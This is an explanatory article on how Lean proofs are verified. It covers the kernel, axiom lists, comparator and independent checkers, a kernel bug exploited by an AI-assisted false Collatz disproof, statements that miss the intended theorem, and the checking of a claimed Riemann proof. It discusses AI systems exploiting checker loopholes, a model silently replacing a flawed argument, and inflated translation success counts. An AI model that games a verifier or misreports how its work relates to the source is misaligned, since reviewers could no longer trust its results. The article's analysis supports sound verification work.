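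The kernel treats a statement as a type, meaning a description that objects may fit, and a proof as an object that fits it. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide by Chris Bailey, who also wrote an independent checker, describes the main step as working out the type of the proof term and testing whether it agrees with the statement of the theorem, calculating where necessary. Here the kernel calculates 2 × 1 + 1, gets 3, and accepts the proof. If the author gives 2 as the witness, the sum comes to 5 and Lean rejects the proof. Even if a faulty tactic reported success, the kernel would redo the sum and reject the result.

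The kernel has no information about where a term came from, so it gives the same result whether a Fields Medalist wrote the term or a program found it by random search. Referees, by contrast, take account of who wrote a paper.

An author's honesty does matter for the software around the kernel, because building a Lean project runs programs the author wrote, and these could damage the computer or change what the user sees. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, therefore recommends different checks for honest and "malicious" proofs, and as a precaution it treats all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. It describes four checks, each stricter than the last.

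| Check | What it can catch |
|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | Errors and unfinished steps in the proof itself |
| List of axioms | Unfinished proofs and added assumptions anywhere in the results the theorem uses |
| Replay of the stored proof through the kernel | Theorems that the author's code stored without a kernel check |
| Comparator, run with several checkers | Altered statements, hostile code, and faults that only some of the checkers have |

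Lean can list the axioms that a proof depends on. Most Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms, and any others on the list need an explanation. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) said that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Lean also lets users leave a placeholder where a proof is missing, and the placeholder appears on the list as an axiom.

For the strictest check, someone the user trusts writes a "challenge" file that contains the statement without a proof. The comparator program builds the author's solution in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and confirms that the solution's statement exactly matches the one in the challenge file. It then exports the proof to a file, which the checkers read outside the sandbox without running any of the author's code. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny ran the individual steps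 on a trivial theorem, 2 + 2 = 4. The theorem used no axioms, but Bailey's checker, nanoda, still had to check 38 declarations, including the definitions that the statement needs.

A checker can also stop without accepting or rejecting a proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that two of the checkers supplied with Lean found no error but stopped because they did not support a construction in the proof. A newer version of one of them accepted the whole file.

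### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard wrote his November post for Xena in response to two opposite views of the Lean code in OpenAI's release. Some people assumed that a paper with Lean code must be correct. Others thought that Lean's bugs, and the tendency of AI systems to exploit loopholes, made the code almost worthless as evidence. Buzzard thinks the code is important evidence, but only after someone has answered four questions about it:

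1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that the paper claims?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement, without unstated axioms?
4. Does the proof exploit a fault in the checker?

The small website Artificial Wasteland checked the 26 Lean files behind its own pages against all four questions. Its report, *The Footprint Moved*, says that six kernels accepted every file, so the site found no sign of a problem under the fourth question. But two files no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved. Eight theorems also used a standard axiom that the pages had not listed. In one example, the extra axiom appeared only because Lean had switched to a different library proof of a minor fact, so it did not indicate an error.

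The second question took a lot of computing power to answer for Anthropic's 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem. When the company asked Buzzard to look at the code, he tried to compile it in a sandbox, but his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) reports that compiling the code took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib. Buzzard then ran comparator, and the proof passed.

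The code follows Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's 1995 account of Wiles's argument. Its version of the argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more, but an earlier formal proof covers the smaller odd primes. Buzzard was already 99.9 percent sure that the proof was right, so he learned almost nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem. He was more interested in what similar projects might find in his own field, where some papers assume results that are "known to the experts". A formal proof can't rely on such a result until somebody has proved it or openly listed it as an assumption.

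Buzzard had to borrow the machine from the company whose work he was checking, and most mathematicians couldn't have run the check. Exporting helps, because one person can compile the code and give everyone else a file to recheck. In October, de Moura wrote that this method did not yet scale to the largest projects, one of which exceeds 50 million lines. The method has since improved, and in November one of the new checkers finished checking the exported Riemann proof, which is longer than the Fermat code, in just over three minutes on a large machine.

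### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 3, for example, this gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with the help of AI. It contained no placeholders, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it.

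Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the same fault could have "proved" any theorem or its opposite. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the failure to two unrelated programming mistakes. The kernel left out a check on one kind of definition. Nanoda performed that check, but the old copy left out a different one, and the false proof got through both gaps. De Moura says the fault was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic.

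Jeremy Chen had reported the mistake in nanoda, and it had been fixed, a week before anyone reported the one in the kernel. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that both mistakes were found in the same month because AI models had just become good enough to find them.

Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. They later made the kernel's check stricter and added the false proof to a public set of tests for checkers. Their online comparator service now runs nanoda by default and follows its updates daily.

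Some users also wanted to restrict the features that let code reach the kernel without the elaborator, which would have caught the bad step. De Moura called this misguided, because the kernel is supposed to reject bad proofs by itself and a determined attacker could get around the elaborator in other ways.

### More faults found with AI

Other people were also using AI to find faults in Lean at about the same time. In April 2026, *who watches the watchers* described a test in which Claude ran more than 100 million automated trials on a compression library and found a memory fault in Lean's runtime, which compiled Lean programs need to run. Three days before Kumar published his file, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) announced a fix for a different kernel soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug did not affect proofs checked with comparator.

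After the Collatz incident, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. They found and fixed several more programming mistakes. Nanoda had none of them, so it would have rejected false proofs that relied on them. The search continued into August, and de Moura published a second postmortem on the 24th.

A fault outside the kernel can also mislead someone who looks only at the screen. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying blue check marks beside a very short and meaningless proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The fault was in a function that handles text, and Ilunga's team found it while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The next version of Lean fixed it.

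People found most of these bugs by deliberately looking for them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to, and he regards the apparent examples as publicity stunts. His observation is reassuring but covers only the cases he has seen. Tao's warning about AI systems that exploit a measure also applies if developers reward a model for proofs that a checker accepts.

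### Checkers that come with a proof

Because fixing known faults leaves unknown ones in place, Breitner wanted a checker that was mathematically proven never to accept a false theorem. He started on 30 July. His first attempt justified each step in a simpler logic, so that every accepted proof came with its own guarantee, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow.

Breitner then developed con-leche, a checker written in Lean with a single proof that covers every run. Claude wrote both the program and its proof under his close supervision. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In this model, each statement corresponds to a set, and each proof of the statement corresponds to a member of that set. A contradiction corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can't accept a proof of a contradiction.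 This means con-leche's algorithm can't contain a mistake like the kernel's Collatz fault. It also addresses the worry that Lean's logic might be inconsistent even if implemented perfectly.

The guarantee still depends on assumptions, including that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable, and most mathematicians will find this one easy to accept. Hales points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate ordinary set theory into the type theory behind Lean. The paper also translates a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets.

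The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche. This looks circular, because a fault in the kernel could have let a bad proof through, but only if it affected this particular proof. The proof is also about con-leche's source code, whereas a computer runs a compiled version, so a mistake in Lean's compiler or runtime could produce a wrong verdict. The runtime has had mistakes, including the memory fault found in April.

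Breitner made a second checker, con-ron, to reduce this last risk. He used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then used the verification tool Aeneas to prove that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. A compiler error would have to affect both languages in the same way to mislead both checkers. But con-ron relies on con-leche's proof of consistency, so if that proof had a flaw, the two checkers could agree and both be wrong.

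The extra assurance does not slow checking. According to de Moura, con-leche checks Mathlib with about 31% fewer machine instructions than the official kernel, and finishes in about 100 seconds with eight threads. Another checker, lean4lean, may soon have its own proof. Breitner mentioned rumours in December that an AI had completed the missing theory, but nobody had published it.

### Paulson's criticism and de Moura's case for proof terms

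Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks that Lean's design invites soundness bugs because it builds so much into the kernel, the part that users have to trust (*Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson 2026). The Collatz fault was in the kernel's code for an elaborate kind of definition. In Isabelle, developers construct such definitions from a few basic principles, outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction can't introduce a contradiction. Paulson admits that this is tedious, but he borrows a comparison from Bertrand Russell to liken it to honest toil and Lean's approach to theft.

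Paulson also considers stored proof terms unnecessary. Isabelle uses an approach that Robin Milner devised about fifty years ago. As Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains, the software protects a type of object called a theorem, which other code can obtain only by calling a small set of trusted functions. The system doesn't have to keep the proof, because a theorem can't be created without following the rules. Lean keeps the proof so that other programs can recheck it, which takes a lot of memory. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. In the Collatz incident the independent checker failed too, and he knew of no case in which one had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

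De Moura's postmortem appeared two days later and partly answers this. Nanoda caught all the mistakes that Selsam's search had found in the kernel. Paulson's challenge seems to require that nanoda discover mistakes in ordinary use, and these had already been found by a deliberate search. But running both nanoda and the kernel would have protected an editor from any proof that exploited them.

De Moura's stronger argument concerns authors who may be trying to cheat. A stranger can check an exported proof term with a different program, on a computer other than the one that ran the author's code. In a system like Isabelle, the theorem normally exists inside the running software, so someone who doubts it has to rerun the author's files in the same system. This makes proof terms well suited to AI-generated work, which Lean's manual treats as a possible attempt to cheat.

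The two arguments are compatible, since Lean could have a smaller kernel and still export its proofs. Its developers are already working to simplify the logic that checkers have to implement. Paulson concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and he recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle (a verified version of HOL Light) to people who care most about soundness. Mathematicians who followed this advice would have to give up Mathlib.

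### Why failure rates don't multiply

Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one false proof in a thousand. Multiplying the rates suggests that only one in a million would get past both, but a second checker, like a second referee, may well miss what the first one missed. The general formula is

P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first did).

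If two checkers each miss one in 1,000 false proofs and their errors are independent, both will miss one in a million. If the second checker instead misses a fifth of the false proofs that the first one misses, both will miss one in 5,000, which is 200 times as many.

Different checkers can share faults. The developers of lean4lean had closely followed the official kernel's treatment of definitions, so their program had the same fault in the Collatz incident and would have added no protection. Programmers who work separately may also make the same mistake in a difficult part of the logic. *Type Checking in Lean 4* compares checkers to overlapping circles in a Venn diagram, where someone who runs several has to trust that the region common to all of them contains no soundness faults. That region should be smaller if the checkers are built with different programming tools.

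A failure rate describes proofs written without regard to the checkers' weaknesses. Someone who deliberately searches for a false proof that both checkers accept may find one, even if such proofs are extremely rare. The mistakes in the kernel and in nanoda were unrelated, but one file exploited both. The risk from a deliberate search depends on whether any false proof passes both checkers and how hard it is to find.

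### Trusting a checker and trusting a referee

Someone who accepts a theorem because a referee approved it is relying on one confidential reading of one paper, and the next paper will have a different referee.

Relying on comparator also means trusting that the logic is sound, that at least one of the checkers is free of any fault the proof exploits, that the sandbox holds, that the hardware calculates correctly, and that the challenge file states the intended theorem. Except for the challenge file, these requirements are much the same for every theorem. The software is public, so anyone can test it, and a repair benefits every later user. After fixing the Collatz fault, Lean's developers could run existing proofs through the corrected kernel, whereas nobody could have corrected whatever misled Kempe's readers in 1879 and then had them recheck every other paper they had approved.

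A fault in the kernel casts doubt on all the theorems people have checked with it until someone rechecks them, whereas a careless referee affects only the papers they read. The kernel also checks surprising results the same way as routine ones. A specialist who received a disproof of the Collatz conjecture would look for an error from the first page, but the kernel checked Kumar's file by the same rules it applies to a proof that 3 is odd.

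## Whether the checked code matches the claim

Kumar's disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed because two checkers had faults, but a worthless disproof can also pass when every checker works. Suppose someone writes the conjecture in Lean as "every natural number eventually reaches 1". Lean counts zero as a natural number, and half of zero is zero, so a sequence that starts at zero stays there. The formal statement is therefore false, and any sound checker will accept a short proof of this. That proof would have no bearing on the real conjecture, which concerns only positive whole numbers.

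A proof checker confirms only that the formal proof establishes the formal statement. Readers of an AI-written paper with Lean code also need to know whether that statement matches the paper's theorem and whether the formal proof follows the paper's argument. If the statement is wrong, the theorem may still be open. If only the argument differs, the theorem is proved, but nobody has checked the paper's explanation of why it holds.

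### Formal statements that miss the theorem

Kevin Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem also allows zero by mistake. He points out in the Xena post that Lean would never accept a proof of it. An AI system that tried to prove it would fail, and somebody would probably notice the error.

A misstatement that is true but too easy is more dangerous, because an AI system can prove it and every checker will accept the proof. This can happen when the conditions in a theorem contradict each other. For example, "Every odd number divisible by 4 is a sum of two cubes" is true because no odd number is divisible by 4. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post on the noze company blog, describes the outcome of such errors as "a theorem that is true and off target".

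*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) collects several cases in which the checked code did not match the claim. In one project, a shortcut in a definition let Lean accept 34 of 71 tasks without any real proof. In a formalisation from kinetic theory, which studies gases as large collections of particles, human reviewers caught a statement that was only trivially true because of a class of objects it referred to. Test problems for AI systems have similar faults. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* audited five widely used Lean collections and reported 4,833 findings. Software could confirm 398 of them outright, including statements with counterexamples and theorems whose conditions nothing satisfies. The faults raised some AI systems' scores and lowered others', because trivial problems are easy to prove and false ones are impossible to prove.

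*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a much larger failure. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. Lean users soon examined them. Meta had counted 56 percent of the target statements in one book as done, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in algebraic geometry the system had succeeded only on material already in Mathlib. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to test whether the translations were faithful.

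AI translation can do far better than this. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that turns research papers into Lean projects, all of which compiled without placeholders for missing proofs. Experts audited 494 of the formalised items and judged 473 faithful to the source. The other 21, about 4 percent, had also passed Lean's checks. Translations with that error rate are useful, but the rate is too high to accept a claim about a famous problem without reading the formal statement.

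### Statements that take thousands of lines

A reader can check the Fermat statement in a minute because Mathlib already defines everything in it. The Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem in algebraic geometry, is much harder to state. Mathlib doesn't yet define some of the necessary objects, such as the cycle class map, which is Buzzard's example. A formal statement proposed for Google DeepMind's collection of open conjectures therefore needs more than 10,000 additional lines, not counting any proof. A mistake as small as Fermat's zero could be anywhere in those lines.

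The file that states the classification of finite simple groups imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. According to Buzzard, about 5,600 of those lines matter for the meaning of the theorem. They include the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. Axiom's proof is about 7,700 times as long as those 5,600 lines, so checking the statement is a far smaller job than reading the proof. But as of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups.

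He thinks that by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it, because many mistakes in the definitions would make the theorem false. If the code's definition of the Monster described some other group, for example, the real Monster would be missing from the list and the theorem could not be proved. But the proof would not reveal a definition that is too loose. If one entry on the list accidentally included every finite simple group, the theorem would be true and trivial. That is unlikely here, since the agents followed the published proof in such detail, but a reader with only an hour should spend it looking for loose definitions.

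Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers an impressive achievement but not the conjecture. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) suggested that the code for the paper on the homotopy hypothesis also omits the main theorem. Voevodsky and Kapranov mistakenly believed they had proved this hypothesis, which is Grothendieck's idea about ∞-groupoids.

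OpenAI never said that this code covered the main theorems. Buzzard has the impression that the company published before some of the formalisations were finished. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its repository notes that the results are at different stages of verification. But readers could easily assume that the Lean code accompanying a paper proves the result in the title.

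### Ways to check a statement

Comparator, the program that matches a proof against a separately written challenge file, prevents an author from quietly changing the statement, but it cannot check whether the challenge file states the right theorem. For example, OpenAI's folder of comparator challenges contains the statement of Lech's Corollary 5.4. Running comparator on it would confirm the corollary but show nothing about the conjecture.

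It therefore matters who writes the challenge file and when. In December 2025, Rute suggested preparing such files for many open problems, but warned that they could also contain mistakes. If experts write and discuss a statement before any proof exists, it can't have been adjusted to suit the proof.

Experts can also review the definitions that a statement uses. Mathlib requires human review, so a theorem stated entirely with Mathlib's definitions leaves little to check. Other libraries have given up some of this protection to grow faster. Lean Pool, for example, relies on automated style checks and the judgement of language models. A mistranslated statement in Mathlib does not invalidate later formal proofs built on it, because Lean uses the statement as written, whatever its author meant. Bastounis and colleagues therefore overstate the danger when they warn that one such error could invalidate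 every result that depends on it. A wrong definition does more harm, because it changes the meaning of every later theorem that uses it.

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* used both comparator and expert review to check a formalized result from quantum complexity theory. Language models wrote all the Lean code, and comparator confirmed that the statement they proved matched a separate target statement. The project's team recognised that Lean could not check whether the target matched the original paper, so one of that paper's authors joined them in reviewing it. They read the theorem and everything it depended on, down to Lean's basic notions, looking for weakened conclusions and extra assumptions.

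People can test a formal definition as well as read it. Someone who has defined the Monster in Lean can try to prove that it has the right number of elements. If it has a different number, the definition is wrong. AI systems can do much of this work. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), the researchers told an AI auditor to look for subtle errors and that an easy proof or disproof would be "a wonderful outcome". A theorem that took a journal article to prove should not have a three-line proof, so finding one suggests that the formal statement is wrong.

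Two groups could also write the formal statement separately and then prove in Lean that each version implies the other. This catches slips that only one group made, but not a misreading of the literature that both groups share.

| Defence | What software can do | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Confirm that the proof's statement matches the challenge file | Confirm that the challenge file states the intended theorem |
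| Expert review | List every definition the statement depends on | Judge whether the definitions are the standard ones |
| Test lemmas | Check the proof of each test | Choose tests that would expose a likely mistake |
| Independent restatement | Check that the versions are equivalent | Judge whether either version matches the literature |

Software can make the remaining reading easier. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) displays each assumption of a Lean theorem beside the matching phrase in the paper and marks any that the paper leaves unstated. An author can then confirm each assumption without reading the Lean proofs. The system also found mistakes in the source material. It proved 20 of the 29 results in one paper on neural causal models and refuted two, neither of them a main result.

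In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) return to the argument they made with Perlis in 1979 and list specification first among three fatal weaknesses of automated proof. They are right that a theorem must be specified correctly whatever checker is used. But a longer proof doesn't make the specification harder to check. A mathematician who knows what the Riemann hypothesis says can compare a formal statement with it without understanding the proof, whether the proof has a thousand lines or 17 million.

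### A wrong proof that became a correct one

A correct formal statement with a valid formal proof establishes the theorem. Many people also take it as confirmation of the written proof in the accompanying paper, an inference that Bastounis and colleagues dispute. Their argument starts from how AI systems usually do autoformalisation. Given a correct formal statement and a written proof as a guide, the system drafts a formal proof, runs Lean, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process tests whether the final version follows the written proof. If the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

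They give a small example with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. Their deliberately wrong proof says that −1 is a double root and 1 a single root, so that

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²,

and that both factors are nonnegative for x ≥ −1. Setting x = 0 exposes the mistake, since p(0) = 1 but the product is −1. The first factor is also negative whenever x is less than 1. The correct factorisation has the double root at 1:

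p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1).

The square is never negative, and x + 1 is nonnegative for x ≥ −1, so the theorem is true.

The researchers gave the wrong proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model worked out the correct roots and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean accepted the code might conclude that the original argument was right.

A correct argument can change in translation too. The researchers proved that tr(A²), the sum of the diagonal entries of A², is never negative when A is a symmetric matrix of real numbers. Their proof first changes coordinates to make A diagonal. The model skipped that step in its Lean version and used symmetry to write tr(A²) as the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. Both proofs are correct, but the Lean proof doesn't verify the change of coordinates.

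### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The same thing happened in a paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of a viscous fluid such as water and are the subject of a Millennium Prize problem. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can blow up, meaning that it develops a singularity after a finite time. OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can blow up, along with a similar result for the Euler equations, which ignore viscosity. It published written papers and Lean formalisations of both. In October, Hales included blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, in which an outside force acts on the fluid, in his list of theorems with formal proofs.

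Bastounis and colleagues compared the Navier–Stokes paper with its code. One mismatch is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns a function F on a torus, meaning that F repeats in two directions. An operator N takes the derivative of a function in one fixed direction. The lemma reverses this operation and bounds the result, N⁻¹F. If ‖G‖ₘ denotes the largest size of G and its derivatives up to order m, the two versions are

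paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

code: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where Cₘ and Kₘ are constants that don't depend on F. The paper needs control of four extra derivatives of F and the code needs five, so the code proves a weaker bound.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. One can write F as a sum of waves with frequencies k. Control of m + 4 derivatives makes the size of each wave fall at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. Reversing N can multiply this by |k|, and taking m derivatives of the result multiplies it by |k|ᵐ, which leaves terms of size about 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, a sum of such terms converges if the exponent is greater than 2, so four extra derivatives are enough. The code uses a more cautious argument that leaves an exponent of 4 and therefore requires one more derivative.

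By this count, the paper's bound looks right, but Lean checked a different bound, which was all the formal proof needed. Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct.

In their other main example, the mismatch is deeper. To show that two solutions of the equations must be the same, the paper bounds a term involving their difference in pressure. Its bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities near a given region. The code's bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and the paper's inequality does not follow directly from it. The code also replaces a published theorem that the paper cites with a simpler fact and a different chain of inequalities.

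The researchers spent a great deal of time checking these passages by hand, but when they told GPT-6 Astra which passage worried them, it described each mismatch in less than four minutes. They also expect substantial mismatches in the Euler paper, though they have taken only a preliminary look at it.

The blow-up theorem is proved, because its formal proof doesn't depend on the paper's versions of these steps. Mathematicians still need to check the paper's own argument, because they often take a lemma or a method from a paper without using its main theorem, and the formal proof doesn't support a lemma that the code has replaced with a weaker statement.

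### What the undecidability theorem covers

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can translate mathematics perfectly. They imagine a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients and picks one of them, p. The textbook defines n as the least natural number for which the equation

p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. That identity holds for every number, so there seems to be nothing to check. But if the equation has a solution for every n, then there is no least n without one, and r is undefined.

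The number r in the textbook's remark doesn't exist when p is x₁ + x₂ − n, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 always give a solution. Mathlib's function for finding the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function therefore sets n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity as a statement about the number 1.

The researchers prove that with nine or more unknowns x, no algorithm can determine for every polynomial whether n exists, even with a hypothetical device that solves the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. They then construct harder and harder versions of the example, without limit. A translator that always either gives a faithful translation or correctly reports that none exists would have to solve all of them, so no such translator can exist.

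The theorem allows for a translator that sometimes declines to answer. It could ask the author to prove that n exists, as a good referee would. Bastounis and colleagues treat how to design a system that produces only faithful translations as an open problem. Their theorem also doesn't favour human translators, since people have no general method for deciding whether n exists either.

The theorem also doesn't show how often AI systems will mistranslate ordinary papers, which usually prove that an object exists before using it. Similarly, programmers regularly prove that particular programs stop, even though the halting problem has no general solution. The Navier–Stokes comparison and the 21 unfaithful items in *Paper2Lean* are better evidence of what goes wrong in practice.

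### Making the code follow the paper

In *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026), a mathematician at EPFL recommends formalisation to authors who are unsure of a proof, because they can see whether the argument breaks. This works if whoever writes the code has to follow the argument and report where it fails. If an AI system repairs the proof without saying so, as GPT-6 Astra did with the cubic, the author does not learn where the original argument failed.

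Some newer systems try to prevent this. *AIProver* (2026) instructs its AI to turn each intermediate lemma in a written proof into a Lean lemma and use it at the same point in the argument. The AI must also keep the same method, such as induction or contradiction. It may automate routine steps but may not replace the whole argument with a different one.

Authors can also publish a map between the written proof and the code. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), a paper written largely by AI systems under one person's direction, links every numbered statement and step of its own proofs to a place in the code. It also lists differences in form, such as exact constants in the code where the text gives only a rate of growth. The human author checked the main Lean definitions and statements. A reader who doubts a step can look it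 up in the code more easily than readers of the Navier–Stokes paper could.

Mismatches of this kind seem to be common. Cole (2026) reports in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* that Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich found inconsistencies in publications from OpenAI and Axiom and in 29 other AI-assisted proofs it audited. In several cases, the code used a different method from the paper. Cole describes Buzzard's 38 cases as the same problem, but they are more serious for anyone relying on the code, because the code in those cases doesn't include a statement of the main theorem.

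Vechev's group built HumanLean, a system that produces formal proofs people can compare with the original paper. They used it on nine papers from various fields, and human reviewers found no mismatches. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a system that got one paper in ten wrong would still get all nine right about 39 percent of the time. HumanLean also adds assumptions and results from other papers to the code to make it easier to read. If the code assumes a cited result without proving it, the formal proof is only as reliable as that result.

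De Moura told Cole that "mistakes in stating problems are serious". He was less concerned about a formal proof that takes a different route from the paper, as long as the solution stands. He also questioned whether another AI tool was the answer. He is right to treat misstated problems as more serious than different proofs if the reader only wants to know whether a theorem is true. But a mathematician who wants to use OpenAI's Lemma 8.6 has to either read the proof in the paper or allow for a fifth derivative and cite the code.

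## How the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was verified

The Riemann proof had no accompanying paper that its code could fail to match. As Torres notes, this left the formal statement as the only thing for readers to check. The statement concerns the Riemann zeta function. When s has real part greater than 1, the function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part one half.

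The zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is about 38,000 too high. The hypothesis limits the error there to about 1.1 million, and for every larger number it limits the error to not much more than that number's square root.

### What Alpöge released

On Friday 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note and a Lean archive in 14 parts. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The archive's five main theorems are the Riemann hypothesis and four theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that mathematicians use to study primes in regular sequences, such as the primes ending in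 7.

Alpöge wrote in the note that a prose version drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages and that it would have been inappropriate to post it. Three days later he said on X that the figure was a joke. He had made the text as long as possible because he assumed he couldn't produce anything readable. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at about 60,000 pages, still far more than anyone could referee.

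By Alpöge's account, he chose the direction and Claude found the decisive idea. He started from a method that Stepanov had used to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The method relies on the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting repeated roots as often as they occur. If each of N points is a root repeated at least m times, mN can't exceed D, so N is at most D/m. For a given D, a larger m therefore gives a stronger limit on the number of points.

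Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated root. Maier describes Claude's suggestion as a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. The chain replaces the repeated roots, and its length grows like the square root of the length of the sum over primes that the proof must control. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and acknowledged that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

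According to Quanta Magazine, the result, unlike other recent AI proofs, seemed to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. The Lean code doesn't show how the person and the model divided the work.

Quanta reports that the note's outline of the argument made no sense to experts in the field. One of them wrote that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". A journal editor who had asked that expert for a quick opinion on the note alone would probably have rejected it.

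### The checks of 20 and 21 November

Lean users already had a procedure for checking the proof. Kevin Buzzard had published four questions about Lean code eight days earlier, and Joachim Breitner had just finished con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, compiled the archive and posted results as they came in. Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University also compiled it that day.

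Sutherland recorded these times for 20 November:

| Finished (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors |
| About 18:17 | Replay every module through Lean's kernel | All accepted |
| 19:05 | Run nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted after 28 minutes |
| 21:19 | Run con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted after 3 minutes |
| 21:19 | Compare the five theorems with a separate challenge file | All five match |
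| About 21:55 | Run lean4lean on every module | All accepted |

Five modules exceeded lean4lean's default limit on the number of steps, but passed once Sutherland raised it.

The five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another is a form of the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians use freely. The third lets users treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files in his build with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte. An altered Mathlib could have changed the meaning of "zeta function" without changing the wording of the theorem.

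On the first day, nobody had ruled out that the author's code had interfered with the build. Volunteers then ruled this out by recompiling the archive in a sandbox, which produced exactly the same exported proof. Maier also reports that some of the code uses tactics that skip the usual checks in Lean's front end, so only the kernel could catch a bad step in that code. That was one reason for running so many separate checkers.

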